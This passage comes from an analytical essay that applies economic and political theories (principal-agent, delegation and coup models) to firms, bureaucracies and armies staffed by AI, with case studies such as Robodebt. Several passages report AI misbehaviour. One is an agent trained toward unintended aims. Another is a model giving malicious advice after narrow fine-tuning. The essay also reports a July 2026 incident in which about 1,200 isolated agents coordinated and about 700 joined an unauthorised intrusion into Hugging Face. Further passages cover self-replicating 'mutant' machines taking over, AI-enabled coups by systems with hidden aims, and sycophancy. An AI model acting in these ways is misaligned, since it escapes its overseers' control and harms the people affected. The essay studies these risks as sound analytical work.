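where b and d are constants and q measures how far the services' results have to agree with one another. The exponent γ is below 1 if the same tests work for many different tasks. Suppose b and d are 1, γ is 0.5 and a task uses 16 services. Checking costs 4 if the results are independent, but 29.6 if q is only 0.1. They therefore expect the headless firm to suit research and drafting, and to fail for something like a bank's central ledger, where every entry has to match.

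In a mature system of this kind, adding another service should therefore cost about the same however many there already are, and the coordination cost per task should stay roughly stable as the system grows. Nobody has yet tested either prediction on company data. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that sells software for this market, acknowledge that they assumed rather than derived that γ is below 1.

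Their forecast about firm size rests on a separate argument. In fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as medicine and software, a company's internal tools go out of date, while an outside specialist can spread the cost of updating over hundreds of clients. They therefore expect firms to break up in these fields and consolidate in slower ones such as logistics. The model does not establish this, because its equations have no term for how fast knowledge changes. They also say large firms are slow partly because office politics and career concerns protect teams that perform badly. Those are traits of human staff, and a large firm staffed by copies of one system could replace a bad team quickly. The argument for smaller firms therefore partly depends on firms still having human staff, even though it is meant to explore what happens without them.

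### Larger, smaller or without clear borders

Some of this disagreement is about what "size" means. Klein and Wieczorek often count employees, and mention that WhatsApp had about 55 when it served over 450 million users. Imas and colleagues count people and AI copies together. A company with ten employees and a million agents is small by the first measure and very large by the second, so both papers could be right about it.

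The rest is disputed. AI should make it cheaper both to manage work inside a firm and to buy it from outside. In his footnote on the telephone, Coase argues that an invention's effect on firm size depends on which of these costs it reduces more. Hadfield and Koh emphasise cheaper management, while Klein and Wieczorek expect cheaper outside buying to have the larger effect in fast-moving fields. Imas and colleagues think the outcome depends on which ability improves, so firms may shrink while AI gets better at tasks and then grow abruptly once it coordinates well enough. Choosing between these forecasts with Coase's theory would require measurements of both costs, which nobody has for firms without human staff.

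If both costs became negligible, the theory could no longer locate the edge of the firm, because it does so by comparing them. Liability might then determine where one company ends and the next begins. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of having an AI agent carry out a task as the computing cost plus the expected cost of its mistakes. If the computing costs $1 and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50,000 error, the task costs $51, and cheaper computing could save at most $1. They predict that some mid-sized firms will survive as "trust boutiques" that sell accountability for work done by AI agents. Such a firm would need few people, but they would have to include someone a court could hold responsible.

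### Paying an agent that wants something else

Every firm has to get its staff to do what it wants. Economists usually study this with a principal-agent model, in which the firm is the principal and a staff member is the agent. Suppose the agent's output is effort plus random noise, so the firm cannot tell hard work from good luck. Effort e costs the agent ce²/2, where c measures how unpleasant the work is. The noise has variance σ², and r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. The firm pays a fixed salary plus a bonus equal to a fraction b of output.

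The agent works until a little more effort costs as much as it earns, which happens at e = b/c. Under the usual assumptions (normally distributed noise and constant absolute risk aversion), an uncertain bonus is as bad for the agent as losing rb²σ²/2 for certain. The salary only divides the gains between the two sides, so the best bonus is the one that maximises the total gain:

b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²σ²/2

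Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

If r is 2 and both c and σ² are 1, the best bonus is 1/3 of output, effort is 1/3 and the total gain is 1/6. If r is 0 instead, the bonus is all of the output, effort rises to 1 and the gain to 1/2. The firm in the first case gives up two thirds of the possible gain because its employee is averse to risk.

An AI agent that is indifferent to risk fits this formula as the case where r is 0. Detailed logs of what the agent did would reduce σ², which also pushes the bonus towards 1. If the agent has no dislike of work, c is close to zero and even a tiny bonus produces a lot of effort. The reward signal that developers use in training can play a similar part to money, so the agent does not need to want money. All of these are parameter changes, and on this evidence the theory of incentives covers AI staff.

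The formula assumes that the agent cares only about pay, effort and risk. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to answer customer complaints, and training has also given it the aim of closing complaints quickly, solved or not. This does damage worth 1 that the firm's measure of output misses. The best bonus and the effort are both still 1, and the formula still gives a gain of 1/2, but the firm has actually lost 1/2. No value of b removes the damage, because the bonus did not cause it. The formula has no term for aims that training got wrong, so by the three-way test it is missing a mechanism.

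A critic can reply that economists know a good deal about agents who do the wrong thing. In a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that staff with several duties will neglect the ones that their bonus does not measure. A firm can respond by weakening the bonus, but that works only if the bonus causes the problem, and the urge to close complaints would persist without one. Other models include staff with unusual tastes, but assume that the employer at least knows which tastes are possible.

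An employer may not know what an AI agent is trying to achieve. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI system to writing a contract, since neither can specify everything in advance, and they warn that "we cannot be sure *what* they are optimizing". They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure computer code. The model also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. This result is hard to reconcile with their argument that firms could design AI agents not to shirk, which requires that developers be able to give an agent the aims they intend.

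Dismissal is also a weaker remedy for AI systems, because a firm that deletes one copy and starts another gets the same aims again, whereas a firm that replaces a dishonest clerk will probably get an honest one. Kolt (2025) argues more broadly in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual solutions to agency problems (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work for agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

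The model in *Organizing Intelligence* has the same gap, because it uses a single number for coordination to cover both how well agents communicate and how far they share the firm's goals. Imas and colleagues mention an incident from July 2026 as an example of how AI teams break down. During a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board and exchanged about 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were able to cooperate, but they did so on something nobody had asked them to do. In a firm staffed by such agents, better communication would increase the damage, and a model with one number for both qualities cannot represent this.

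Economists can model machines whose behaviour differs from what their buyers wanted, which the bonus formula leaves out, and at least one pair already has. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some of the machines are "mutants" that multiply faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the others. In every stable outcome the mutants take over, and the economy consists of machines making machines while human consumption falls to zero. This result comes from adding the mutants, since every buyer and seller responds to prices in the ordinary way.

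## Bureaucracies without officials

A customer who dislikes one company can go to another, but people can't choose which tax office assesses them, so they depend heavily on the rules a government department follows and the officials who apply them. Scholars of public administration have long disagreed about how much officials contribute, so their theories imply different effects if software replaced those officials.

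### Rule-followers and policy-makers

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber described the modern official as someone who earns a salary, does not own his post, and applies general rules without regard to the person in front of him or his own likes and dislikes. Weber thought this kind of administration was as superior to older kinds as machines are to handwork. In a 1919 lecture, he said that an official may object to an order he thinks is wrong, but if his superior insists, he must carry it out as if he agreed with it.

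If officials behaved like this, replacing them would change little. Weber observed that a well-run bureaucracy would keep working for an occupying enemy, provided the enemy replaced the people at the top. Such a bureaucracy gives citizens little protection from a bad ruler, whether people or AI systems do the work. Only Weber's explanation of why officials obey depends on their being human. They have a secure income, a career and a pension to lose, whereas an AI system that obeys does so because of how its developers built it.

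Michael Lipsky's view that front-line officials in effect make policy contradicts this picture. He traced their discretion to having too many cases and vague instructions, which they cope with by inventing routines. Chang and Brewer (2022) note that dense rules and clients' demands also constrain these officials. Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno later collected stories from American police officers, teachers and counsellors, who described themselves less as agents of the state than as agents of the citizens they dealt with. They often decided what sort of person they were facing, and what that person deserved, before they considered the rules.

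Such judgement can be kind or prejudiced. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis 2002) gives examples of both from the office that once awarded student grants in the Netherlands. Its officials knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They could also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. After seeing a student arrive by car, the head of the department decided that he could pay for his own education. Software that applied only the written rules would have ended both the phone calls and the assumptions about sewing.

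Lipsky believed that nobody could remove discretion entirely from social programmes. He based that conclusion on the working conditions of human staff, so it no longer follows for an office without front-line staff. This limits the scope of his argument but leaves open whether the discretion disappears or somebody else acquires it.

### When it pays a ruler to delegate

Political scientists have a simple model of why rulers let officials make decisions. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran used a version of it in 1999 to explain when the US Congress leaves decisions to government agencies. Suppose a ruler wants a particular outcome, such as a certain level of flood protection, and call that outcome 0. Events push the actual outcome away from 0 by a shock s, which is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The official sees the shock before acting, but the ruler does not see it.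 The ruler's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0, so missing by 2 is four times as bad as missing by 1.

A ruler who keeps control cannot correct for a shock she does not see. Her best choice is to leave the policy at 0, which makes the outcome s. Her average loss is the average of s² between −1 and 1, which is 1/3.

If she delegates, the official cancels the shock and steers the outcome to the level he prefers, b. Her loss is then b² every time. She therefore delegates when

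b² < 1/3

which means that b has to be less than about 0.58 away from 0. The official's influence comes from his knowledge, because a ruler who wants to use it has to accept some of his preferences too. If b is 0.3, she accepts a loss of 0.09 to avoid one of 0.33.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI officials, if governments control them successfully, will not build up power of their own or challenge authority out of personal conviction. In the model, such an official has b = 0, so the ruler loses nothing by delegating and delegates everything.

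Suppose citizens prefer an outcome of 0.5. A human official whose b is 0.3, perhaps because he lives among them, leaves them with a loss of 0.04. Replacing him with an obedient system moves the outcome to 0, which raises the citizens' loss by 0.21 to 0.25 and gives the ruler a gain of 0.09.

However, citizens can also gain from an obedient AI system. If the official's b were 0.7, the ruler would not trust him and would keep control. The outcome would then depend on the shock, and the citizens' average loss would be 1/3 + 0.25, or about 0.58. An obedient AI system would reduce it to 0.25. If the ruler is an elected government that wants what the voters want, the human official's b of 0.3 is a distortion that voters might want removed.

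All of this is a parameter change, but the model leaves out one part of the gradual disempowerment argument, the possibility that the ruler's own aim changes once a government needs its people less, as the literature on rentier states suggests. The model fixes that aim at 0 no matter who does the work.

The result changes if the ruler does not know b. An AI system's aims may differ from those its developers intended, as with the agents that firms might employ. The ruler's decision then depends on the average of b², which equals the square of the average b plus its variance, so a system that is right on average may still be too unpredictable to trust. Suppose there is a 90% chance that b is 0 and a 10% chance that it is 2. The average loss from delegating is 0.4, so the ruler keeps control even though b is probably 0. If the chance that b is 2 falls to 5%, the average loss falls to 0.2 and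 she delegates. There is still a one in twenty chance that the outcome will be 2, which is twice as far from her aim as the worst shock could have pushed it.

She can also delegate within limits, for example by allowing the system to move the outcome by at most 1 in either direction. A faithful system never needs more than that, since no shock is larger than 1. A system that aims for 2 always reaches the limit, so the outcome is 1 + s and the average loss is 4/3 instead of 4. With a 10% chance of a bad system, the average loss from delegating is now 0.13, and delegating is worthwhile. Laws limit human officials in a similar way, for example by setting a maximum fine. So the old theory already contains a remedy for AI staff with unknown aims, as long as the ruler can tell when a system has exceeded its limit and can stop it.

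### From the front desk to the design office

Long before current AI systems existed, Bovens and Zouridis described offices that had removed most of their front-line officials. The Dutch student grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 set out the assessment in detail, and from then on the computer decided each application and printed the letter. A person looked at a case only if the student objected.

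Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency sends the fine, usually without anyone considering the circumstances. Previously, drivers who could prove a road sign had been missing had a chance of a smaller fine, but the new law did not allow for this.

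Bovens and Zouridis call such an office a "system-level bureaucracy". It employs managers, people who design and maintain the software, and a few staff who answer questions and handle objections. The hundreds of case managers are gone, and their discretion has moved to the designers, who decide how to define a vague term in the law or which databases to link. The designers made policy in Lipsky's sense, for example, when they turned the rules on students' travel expenses into software and chose an interpretation that an administrative court later rejected.

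Bovens and Zouridis thought Weber would have applauded the change, since an official's moods and prejudices could no longer affect a decision. They cite 2000 research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that decisions were legally much better when an expert system, a program that applies coded rules, supported them fully. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily, so partial automation may be worse than full automation or none.

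But Bovens and Zouridis also worried that software would treat unusual cases unjustly by applying the rules too rigidly. They proposed hardship clauses, panels of citizens, parliamentary scrutiny of the software, and publication of its decision rules. These proposals address most current criticisms of automated government, including the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for the software's design.

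Their account leaves less room for the stronger claims about AI, partly because the software they studied suited only "if this, then that" laws. They limited their argument to large offices that process routine cases, and left open whether anything similar would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. AI systems that can read a letter and weigh competing considerations could extend the change to laws that state only a general aim.

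The designers in their account also wrote explicit rules, so a judge could read the rule on travel expenses, compare it with the law and reject it. If developers train a system on thousands of past decisions, nobody may have written the rule it applies, and the discretion does not clearly belong to anyone. Their account traces discretion from one group of people to another and does not cover this possibility, so here the AI claim does add a missing mechanism.

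Bovens and Zouridis also did not ask whether a government's need for hundreds of officials restrains it. They treated the power of front-line staff mainly as a danger that the law had to contain. They therefore anticipated the claim that automation redistributes power within the state, but not the claim that it frees the state from depending on people.

### Robodebt

Australia has the best-documented case of what can happen when a government removes front-line checks. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, had for years compared the incomes that benefit recipients reported with tax office records. When the two differed, an officer checked the file, then contacted the recipient and then the employer. Staff dealt with about 20,000 files a year this way, according to extracts from the official inquiry published in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023).

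The government automated this process from 2015, hoping to recover more money. It wanted to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department usually made in a year, as Information Age reports in *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Recipients now had to prove they did not owe the money.

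The software used simple arithmetic to calculate the debts. It took a person's income for a period from the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights in that period. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have claimed money she was not entitled to. An officer who rang her employer would have found the mistake at once.

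Several people objected at an early stage:

- Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing, as Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Other public servants told the inquiry that they felt silenced, and some left.
- The Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that the scheme might need new legislation.
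- Members of an administrative tribunal ruled against income averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The scheme ended after a recipient took the government to court. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income, and on 27 November the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts.

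By then the scheme had raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people (Carney, *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2026). The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (InDaily Queensland, *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink*, 2023). Carney puts repayments, cancelled debts and compensation at A$2.4 billion, including a further settlement in 2025. The government had expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.5 billion over five years (Money magazine, *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*). In 2023, two parents were considering legal action. Their children had been caught up in the scheme and had taken their own lives.

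In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found that the automation, by removing "the human element", was "a key factor in the harm it did", as IDM quotes in *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Human officers had limited harm partly because they worked slowly. Even officers who cared nothing for the recipients could not have worked through a year's files in a week, so relying on them limited how much damage one bad rule could do.

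But people remained responsible throughout. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a document that mentioned a possible need for legislation and agreed that officials should develop the proposal. Officials in two departments wrote the version that went to Cabinet. It did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found it misleading. The commission also found that elements of misfeasance in public office, the civil wrong of knowingly abusing official power, "appear to exist". It recommended changing the law so that the authorities could discipline former heads of agencies, and it wanted departments to stop leaving legal advice in draft without recording why.

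This evidence is mixed. Proponents of gradual disempowerment can say that front-line staff would have caught the errors. Sceptics can reply that an ordinary computer program was enough to cause the disaster, and that human staff in the rest of the department failed to prevent it. Paul Henman, one of the researchers whom Carney cites, argues in a 2025 article that Robodebt was not a failure of technology. He discusses a public service culture that another witness to the inquiry, Andrew Podger, had called "overly responsive" to ministers. In the delegation model, an overly responsive official has a b close to 0. By that description, some of Australia's senior public servants already behaved much as an obedient AI system would, even though they were human.

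People outside the department stopped the scheme, including lawyers, judges and the recipients who sued. The inquiry then depended on public servants who remembered what they had been told and were willing to say so. An automated department might keep better records, but someone would have to ask for them, and there would be no disillusioned former employees to suggest what to ask for.

The commission recommended more social workers, more face-to-face help and proper consultation of front-line staff. It also said the government should publish the rules of automated decision systems so that independent experts could examine them, as Bovens and Zouridis had proposed 21 years earlier. The government's response in November 2023 included more human staff at Centrelink. Carney argues that the later reforms have restored ways for individuals to challenge a decision but do little to prevent another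 scheme that is flawed throughout.

### The Chancellor Trap

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that having a person approve every government decision often fails to prevent such disasters, because whoever drafts the decisions gradually comes to govern. The person who signs keeps the formal authority, but the drafter chooses which facts to include and which options to offer.

Niu's closest historical parallel comes from China's Ming dynasty. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of chief minister to concentrate power in his hands, which left him with more paperwork than one person could handle. The emperors came to rely on a group of secretaries, the Grand Secretariat, who read the incoming documents and attached a proposed reply to each on a slip of paper. Only the emperor could approve a draft in red ink or write a different answer. In practice, according to a passage Niu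 quotes from the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

Secretaries who draft an emperor's replies can decide most cases because approving a draft takes much less effort than replacing it. Suppose the emperor has ten hours a day for 300 documents, and needs a minute to approve a draft but an hour to investigate a case and write his own reply. Approving all 300 takes five hours. In the other five hours he can replace only five drafts, so the secretaries decide at least 295 of the 300 cases, or more than 98%. Their share hardly depends on how clever or determined the emperor is.

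Niu adds two older cases. In the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried urgent documents to the throne gained power by deciding which ones arrived first. Niu compares them to search software that selects the documents an AI system reads. In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the court, called it a horse, and later punished officials who had contradicted him. Officials who agreed with him out of fear resemble language models that learn in training to agree with their users, because human raters prefer agreeable answers.

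In a modern example, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to identify parents who might be claiming childcare benefits fraudulently. Unlike Robodebt, this scheme kept its human reviewers, and case officers could in principle overrule the algorithm. Niu writes that in practice they could hardly ever clear a family it had marked as high risk. In 2020 a parliamentary committee found that the result was an unprecedented injustice.

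Niu applies the same argument to Robodebt, claiming that the automated system hid the policy's effects from the Cabinet until a royal commission became unavoidable. The dates do not fit this well, because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and the government continued with it for almost three more years. The main problem was that ministers had plenty of warning and did not act on it.

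The Ming case also weakens the Chancellor Trap as evidence that AI makes old theories obsolete, because the secretaries were human. Weber similarly compared ministers to amateurs facing experts. Economists have long studied agents whose work is hard to check, and AI makes drafts much easier to produce without making them equally easy to verify. On this reading, the Chancellor Trap is a change in the parameters of existing theories.

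Niu's drafter seems to conflict with the view of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect AI officials under successful control to have no power base of their own. But the drafter does not need one, because its influence comes from the effort required to check its drafts. If the system drafts what the ruler would have written, she loses nothing by signing. She is at risk when she does not know the system's aims and has no time to find out, which is the case of an unknown b with no enforceable limit.

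Human drafters also had something to lose. The grand secretary Zhang Juzheng ran the Ming government for ten years while the Wanli Emperor was young. After Zhang died in 1582, the emperor stripped him of his honours and confiscated his family's property, which later secretaries were unlikely to forget. A ruler can switch off an AI system or have it retrained, but she cannot deter it by punishing its predecessor unless its developers have given it aims that such a threat would affect. Rival secretaries also had reasons to expose one another's mistakes. A government could recreate some of that rivalry by having systems from different developers draft competing replies.

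Niu similarly proposes a critical second opinion on each draft and a written record of how the reviewer resolved the disagreement. For important decisions, the system would also have to list the documents it found but left out, and the person signing would have to look at the evidence before approving. These measures deliberately slow approval, so an office under pressure to save time will be tempted to drop them.

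Niu also provides one of the few statistical tests of the wider argument. Using data from ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, Niu tests whether governments that offer more services online have fewer publicly known AI failures. A country counts as having a failure in a given year if the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, lists at least one. A rise of 0.1 in the United Nations' index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident the following year.

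The estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the 10% level. A second method gives a result significant at the 5% level but can use only six of the countries. Niu acknowledges that the pattern could mean either that digital governments are safer or that their failures attract less attention. The index also counts services rather than decisions that software makes, and the database includes incidents at private companies. A more direct measure would be the legal quality of individual decisions, which Groothuis and Svensson examined for expert systems in 2000. Even that would not show whether a government had come to depend less on its officials.

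## Armies without soldiers

Officials who object to an order can delay or report it, but soldiers who object can bring down a government. If institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, the effect should be clearest in the armed forces.

### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army for protection against invaders and rebels, but an army strong enough to protect her can also remove her. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

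The usual conclusion is that coups are most likely when a serious threat forces the ruler to strengthen her army. McMahon and Slantchev tested that reasoning with a model of a ruler and a general. The ruler picks a general, whose competence she can see, and gives him military resources. She also chooses the social group he comes from, which determines b, his benefit from the existing order. Benefits run from 0, for someone dead or in prison, to 1, for someone who rules the country. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup, which lowers his payoff by c whether or not it succeeds. Finally, a threat of size T arrives from outside the government, and whoever is in charge must defeat it to keep any benefit.

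Let A be the army's strength, which is the general's competence times his resources. The army beats an opponent of strength X with probability A/(A + X), and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. A loyal general can expect

b × A/(A + T)

and a general who attempts a coup can expect

A/(A + 1) × A/(A + T) − c

Suppose A is 4, b is 0.4 and c is 0.2. If the threat is 1, loyalty is worth 0.32 and a coup 0.44, so the general attempts the coup. If the threat is 6, loyalty is worth 0.16 and a coup 0.12, so he stays loyal. The two are equal at a threat of 4. A general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies, so power is worth less to him when those enemies are strong.

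McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup. She picks the most competent general available, if necessary from a privileged group, and gives him fewer resources if he would still be disloyal. This may leave the country badly defended, but she stays in power. Coups happen in the model because the general often knows more about the threat than she does. If the ruler in the example expects a threat of 6 and gives her general an army of strength 4, he takes over if the threat turns out to be 1. If she expects a small threat, she can keep him loyal by giving him a small army, but it will be too weak if the threat turns out to be large.

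In McMahon and Slantchev's model, soldiers make no decisions. Only the general can refuse the ruler, and the troops go wherever he sends them. McMahon and Slantchev say they are not studying how coups are organised, but they mention that plotters need accomplices, secrecy, and the cooperation or at least the inaction of units outside the plot. They consider whether these needs might make very large armies harder to turn against a ruler, but they think such cases are exceptional.

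This theory therefore does not depend on ordinary soldiers being human. It treats troops as perfectly obedient, a simplification that machines could make more accurate. Automation would mainly lower c, because a general with fewer people to persuade can stage a coup more easily. If c falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example, the threat has to reach 12 instead of 4 to keep him loyal. An army with automated troops and a human general is therefore more dangerous to the ruler than the army it replaced.

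The ruler could also replace the general with an AI system. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who hires no general faces no coup, but she has to meet the threat with her own competence. She would never hire a general less competent than herself. McMahon and Slantchev think it unlikely that no better general exists, except perhaps if the ruler is Napoleon, and they exclude that case by assumption. An AI system that obeyed the ruler and commanded as well as the best general would put any ruler in the excluded case. She could then arm her forces as heavily as the threat required. This changes a parameter of the model, though to a value that the theorists thought too unlikely to analyse.

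### Soldiers who stand aside

Soldiers can also be disloyal without seizing power themselves. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) adds this option to the theory. In the paper's model, a ruler must choose between a competent army and one designed to make coups difficult. The army can stay loyal, stage a coup, or defect by failing to resist a popular uprising or a rebellion. Defection in this wider sense covers soldiers, police or officials who refuse orders, stand aside or change sides.

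Paine argues that rulers who face a strong outside threat often make a mistake if they follow earlier theorists' advice to prioritize competence, because competent armies tend to survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to fight for the old ruler. Suppose an officer's position is worth 10 to him. A moderate opposition would keep the army together and leave him with 8. If he fights for the ruler, he has a 70% chance of keeping the 10 and otherwise loses everything, so fighting is worth 7 and he stands aside. If the rebels plan to dismantle the army and leave him with 1, he fights. Paine concludes that only radical movements, which threaten everyone in the regime's elite, make a competent army loyal.

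This argument depends on human officers being able to have a good life under the next government. For a machine with no career to protect, the 8 in the example becomes 0, so it always fights. The formula still works, so this is also a parameter change, but it removes the reason for defection that Paine adds. However, somebody may still be able to switch the machines off, and that person could expect to do well under the next government.

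East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, stood aside in 1989. On 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, and his security minister, Erich Mielke, ordered mass arrests to stop the protests. Local Stasi offices ignored the order to begin, according to an account cited in *Strength in Numbers* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024).

### Guards who keep the money

Dragu and Gieczewski use the Stasi to illustrate a different weakness. By the 1980s it was the world's largest secret police force relative to population, but corruption and other internal problems had undermined it. They also cite the Russian army, which had a large budget but performed far worse than experts expected after invading Ukraine in February 2022.

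Their model again has two players. A ruler with wealth W gives a security agent a budget B. The agent spends an amount S on actual protection and keeps the rest, and the ruler can neither see nor punish this. The regime survives with probability αS, where α is the agent's competence. If the regime falls, the agent loses a fraction γ of what he has taken. The agent's best choice, when it is positive, is

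S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ)

Suppose W and α are both 1. If γ is 1, so that the agent loses everything when the ruler falls, the ruler's best budget is 0.5. The agent spends half of it, 0.25, on protection, which gives the regime a 25% chance of survival. If γ is 0.8, perhaps because some of the money is abroad, the ruler raises the budget to 0.625, but spending on protection falls to about 0.19. Because a higher budget can go with a weaker force, Dragu and Gieczewski warn researchers not to use security spending as a measure of a regime's strength when corruption is widespread.

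The agent keeps some of the budget at every value of γ. Even the fully dependent agent keeps half, because he protects the regime only to protect what he has taken. A force of machines with no use for money could spend the whole budget on protection. The ruler's best budget would still be 0.5, but the regime's chance of survival would double to 50%. This is a scope change, because the conclusion that the agent always keeps some of the money depends on his wanting money.

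The ruler may benefit less in practice. A company that supplies and maintains the machines also wants money, and it may know much better than the ruler how well they work. If it can overcharge without being caught, the same formula applies, with the company as the agent.

### The evidence on defection

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) has the best-known statistics on whether defection matters. Stephan and Chenoweth collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to end a regime or a foreign occupation, or to secede. They checked the list against several sources and asked experts which cases were missing. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

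The study counted as defection only large-scale, systematic breakdowns in how the security forces carried out orders, not individual desertions. Such breakdowns occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. With controls for factors such as foreign support and how democratic the government was, defections multiplied the relative chance of success by about 46 among 94 nonviolent campaigns. Among 173 violent campaigns, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

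Stephan and Chenoweth say the first result means success is 46 times more likely, but the 46 multiplies the odds of success against failure, not the probability of success. Suppose a campaign without defections has one chance of success for every two of failure, or 33% if partial successes are left out. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 23 chances of success for every one of failure, or about 96%. The effect is still very large, though an estimate of this size from 94 cases is bound to be imprecise.

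They also acknowledge that their design cannot show cause and effect, because it does not record the order of events. Soldiers may change sides because they can see that a government is about to fall. Movements crushed early are missing from the data, which probably makes success look more common than it is. The study also did not find the significant increase in defection that the researchers had expected from nonviolent methods.

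Later work confirms the difference between nonviolent and violent campaigns. According to Diplomatic Courier, a magazine on international affairs, about 50% of nonviolent campaigns and 25% of violent ones succeeded between 1900 and 2015, and the average nonviolent uprising had about 11 times as many observed participants as the average violent one. But Chenoweth reported in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Rulers thus became better at surviving protest while their armies still relied on human soldiers.

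Defection does not guarantee lasting change either, as Chenoweth shows with the example of Egypt in Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017). The Egyptian army let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and removed his elected successor two years later. The army stood aside from an uprising it could expect to survive, which fits Paine's account.

Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns succeeded without large-scale defections, so sceptics could argue that an army that never defects would not make a ruler safe. Stephan and Chenoweth mention that civilians and officials can withdraw their support even when the security forces do not, as in many of the 1989 revolutions. However, the data include only refusals that happened. A ruler who doubts that her troops would obey may give in without ordering them to shoot, and the campaign then counts as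 a success without defections. Obedient machines would remove that doubt. General strikes, one of the most effective nonviolent methods, also work only while the economy needs the strikers.

### Forces loyal to one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar build on the importance of refusal in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. In mature democracies, they argue, military coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An automated force could remove this protection if it met three conditions:

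- The systems would have to be able to replace human soldiers completely.
- Armed forces would have to deploy them widely.
- The systems would have to follow one person's orders even when those orders were illegal.

They do not expect the third condition to hold by default, since governments and the public will press for military systems that obey the law, but they give several reasons why it might. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a legitimate reason to demand obedience. It is hard to specify what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. A war, or the fear of one, could lead a government to deploy systems before it had settled these questions. They note that military AI systems in 2025 were built to follow instructions, while human operators were responsible for staying within the law. If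 a government later removed the operators but kept the design, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.

Their argument does not require a dictatorship, a single dominant AI company or an army without any humans. It also does not depend on whether developers succeed in giving AI systems the aims they intend. A system with hidden aims of its own might help a plotter for a while and then take power itself.

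The third condition matters most to the repackaging charge because it depends on a political decision. Engineers could instead build systems that refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do. Davidson and his co-authors recommend this, but they acknowledge that people may be reluctant to let a machine overrule a commander who insists that an order is legal. A government that automates its army has to decide to keep this check, which human soldiers provide without anyone designing it.

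Parts of this argument are older than the recent literature on AI risk. In a 2016 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, Heather Roff linked autonomous weapons to oppression at home. She used a theory developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which leaders stay in power by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters they cannot do without. Police and soldiers are expensive members of that coalition because they want money and status and may change sides without them. Roff argued that leaders with autonomous weapons could intimidate people they would otherwise have to reward.

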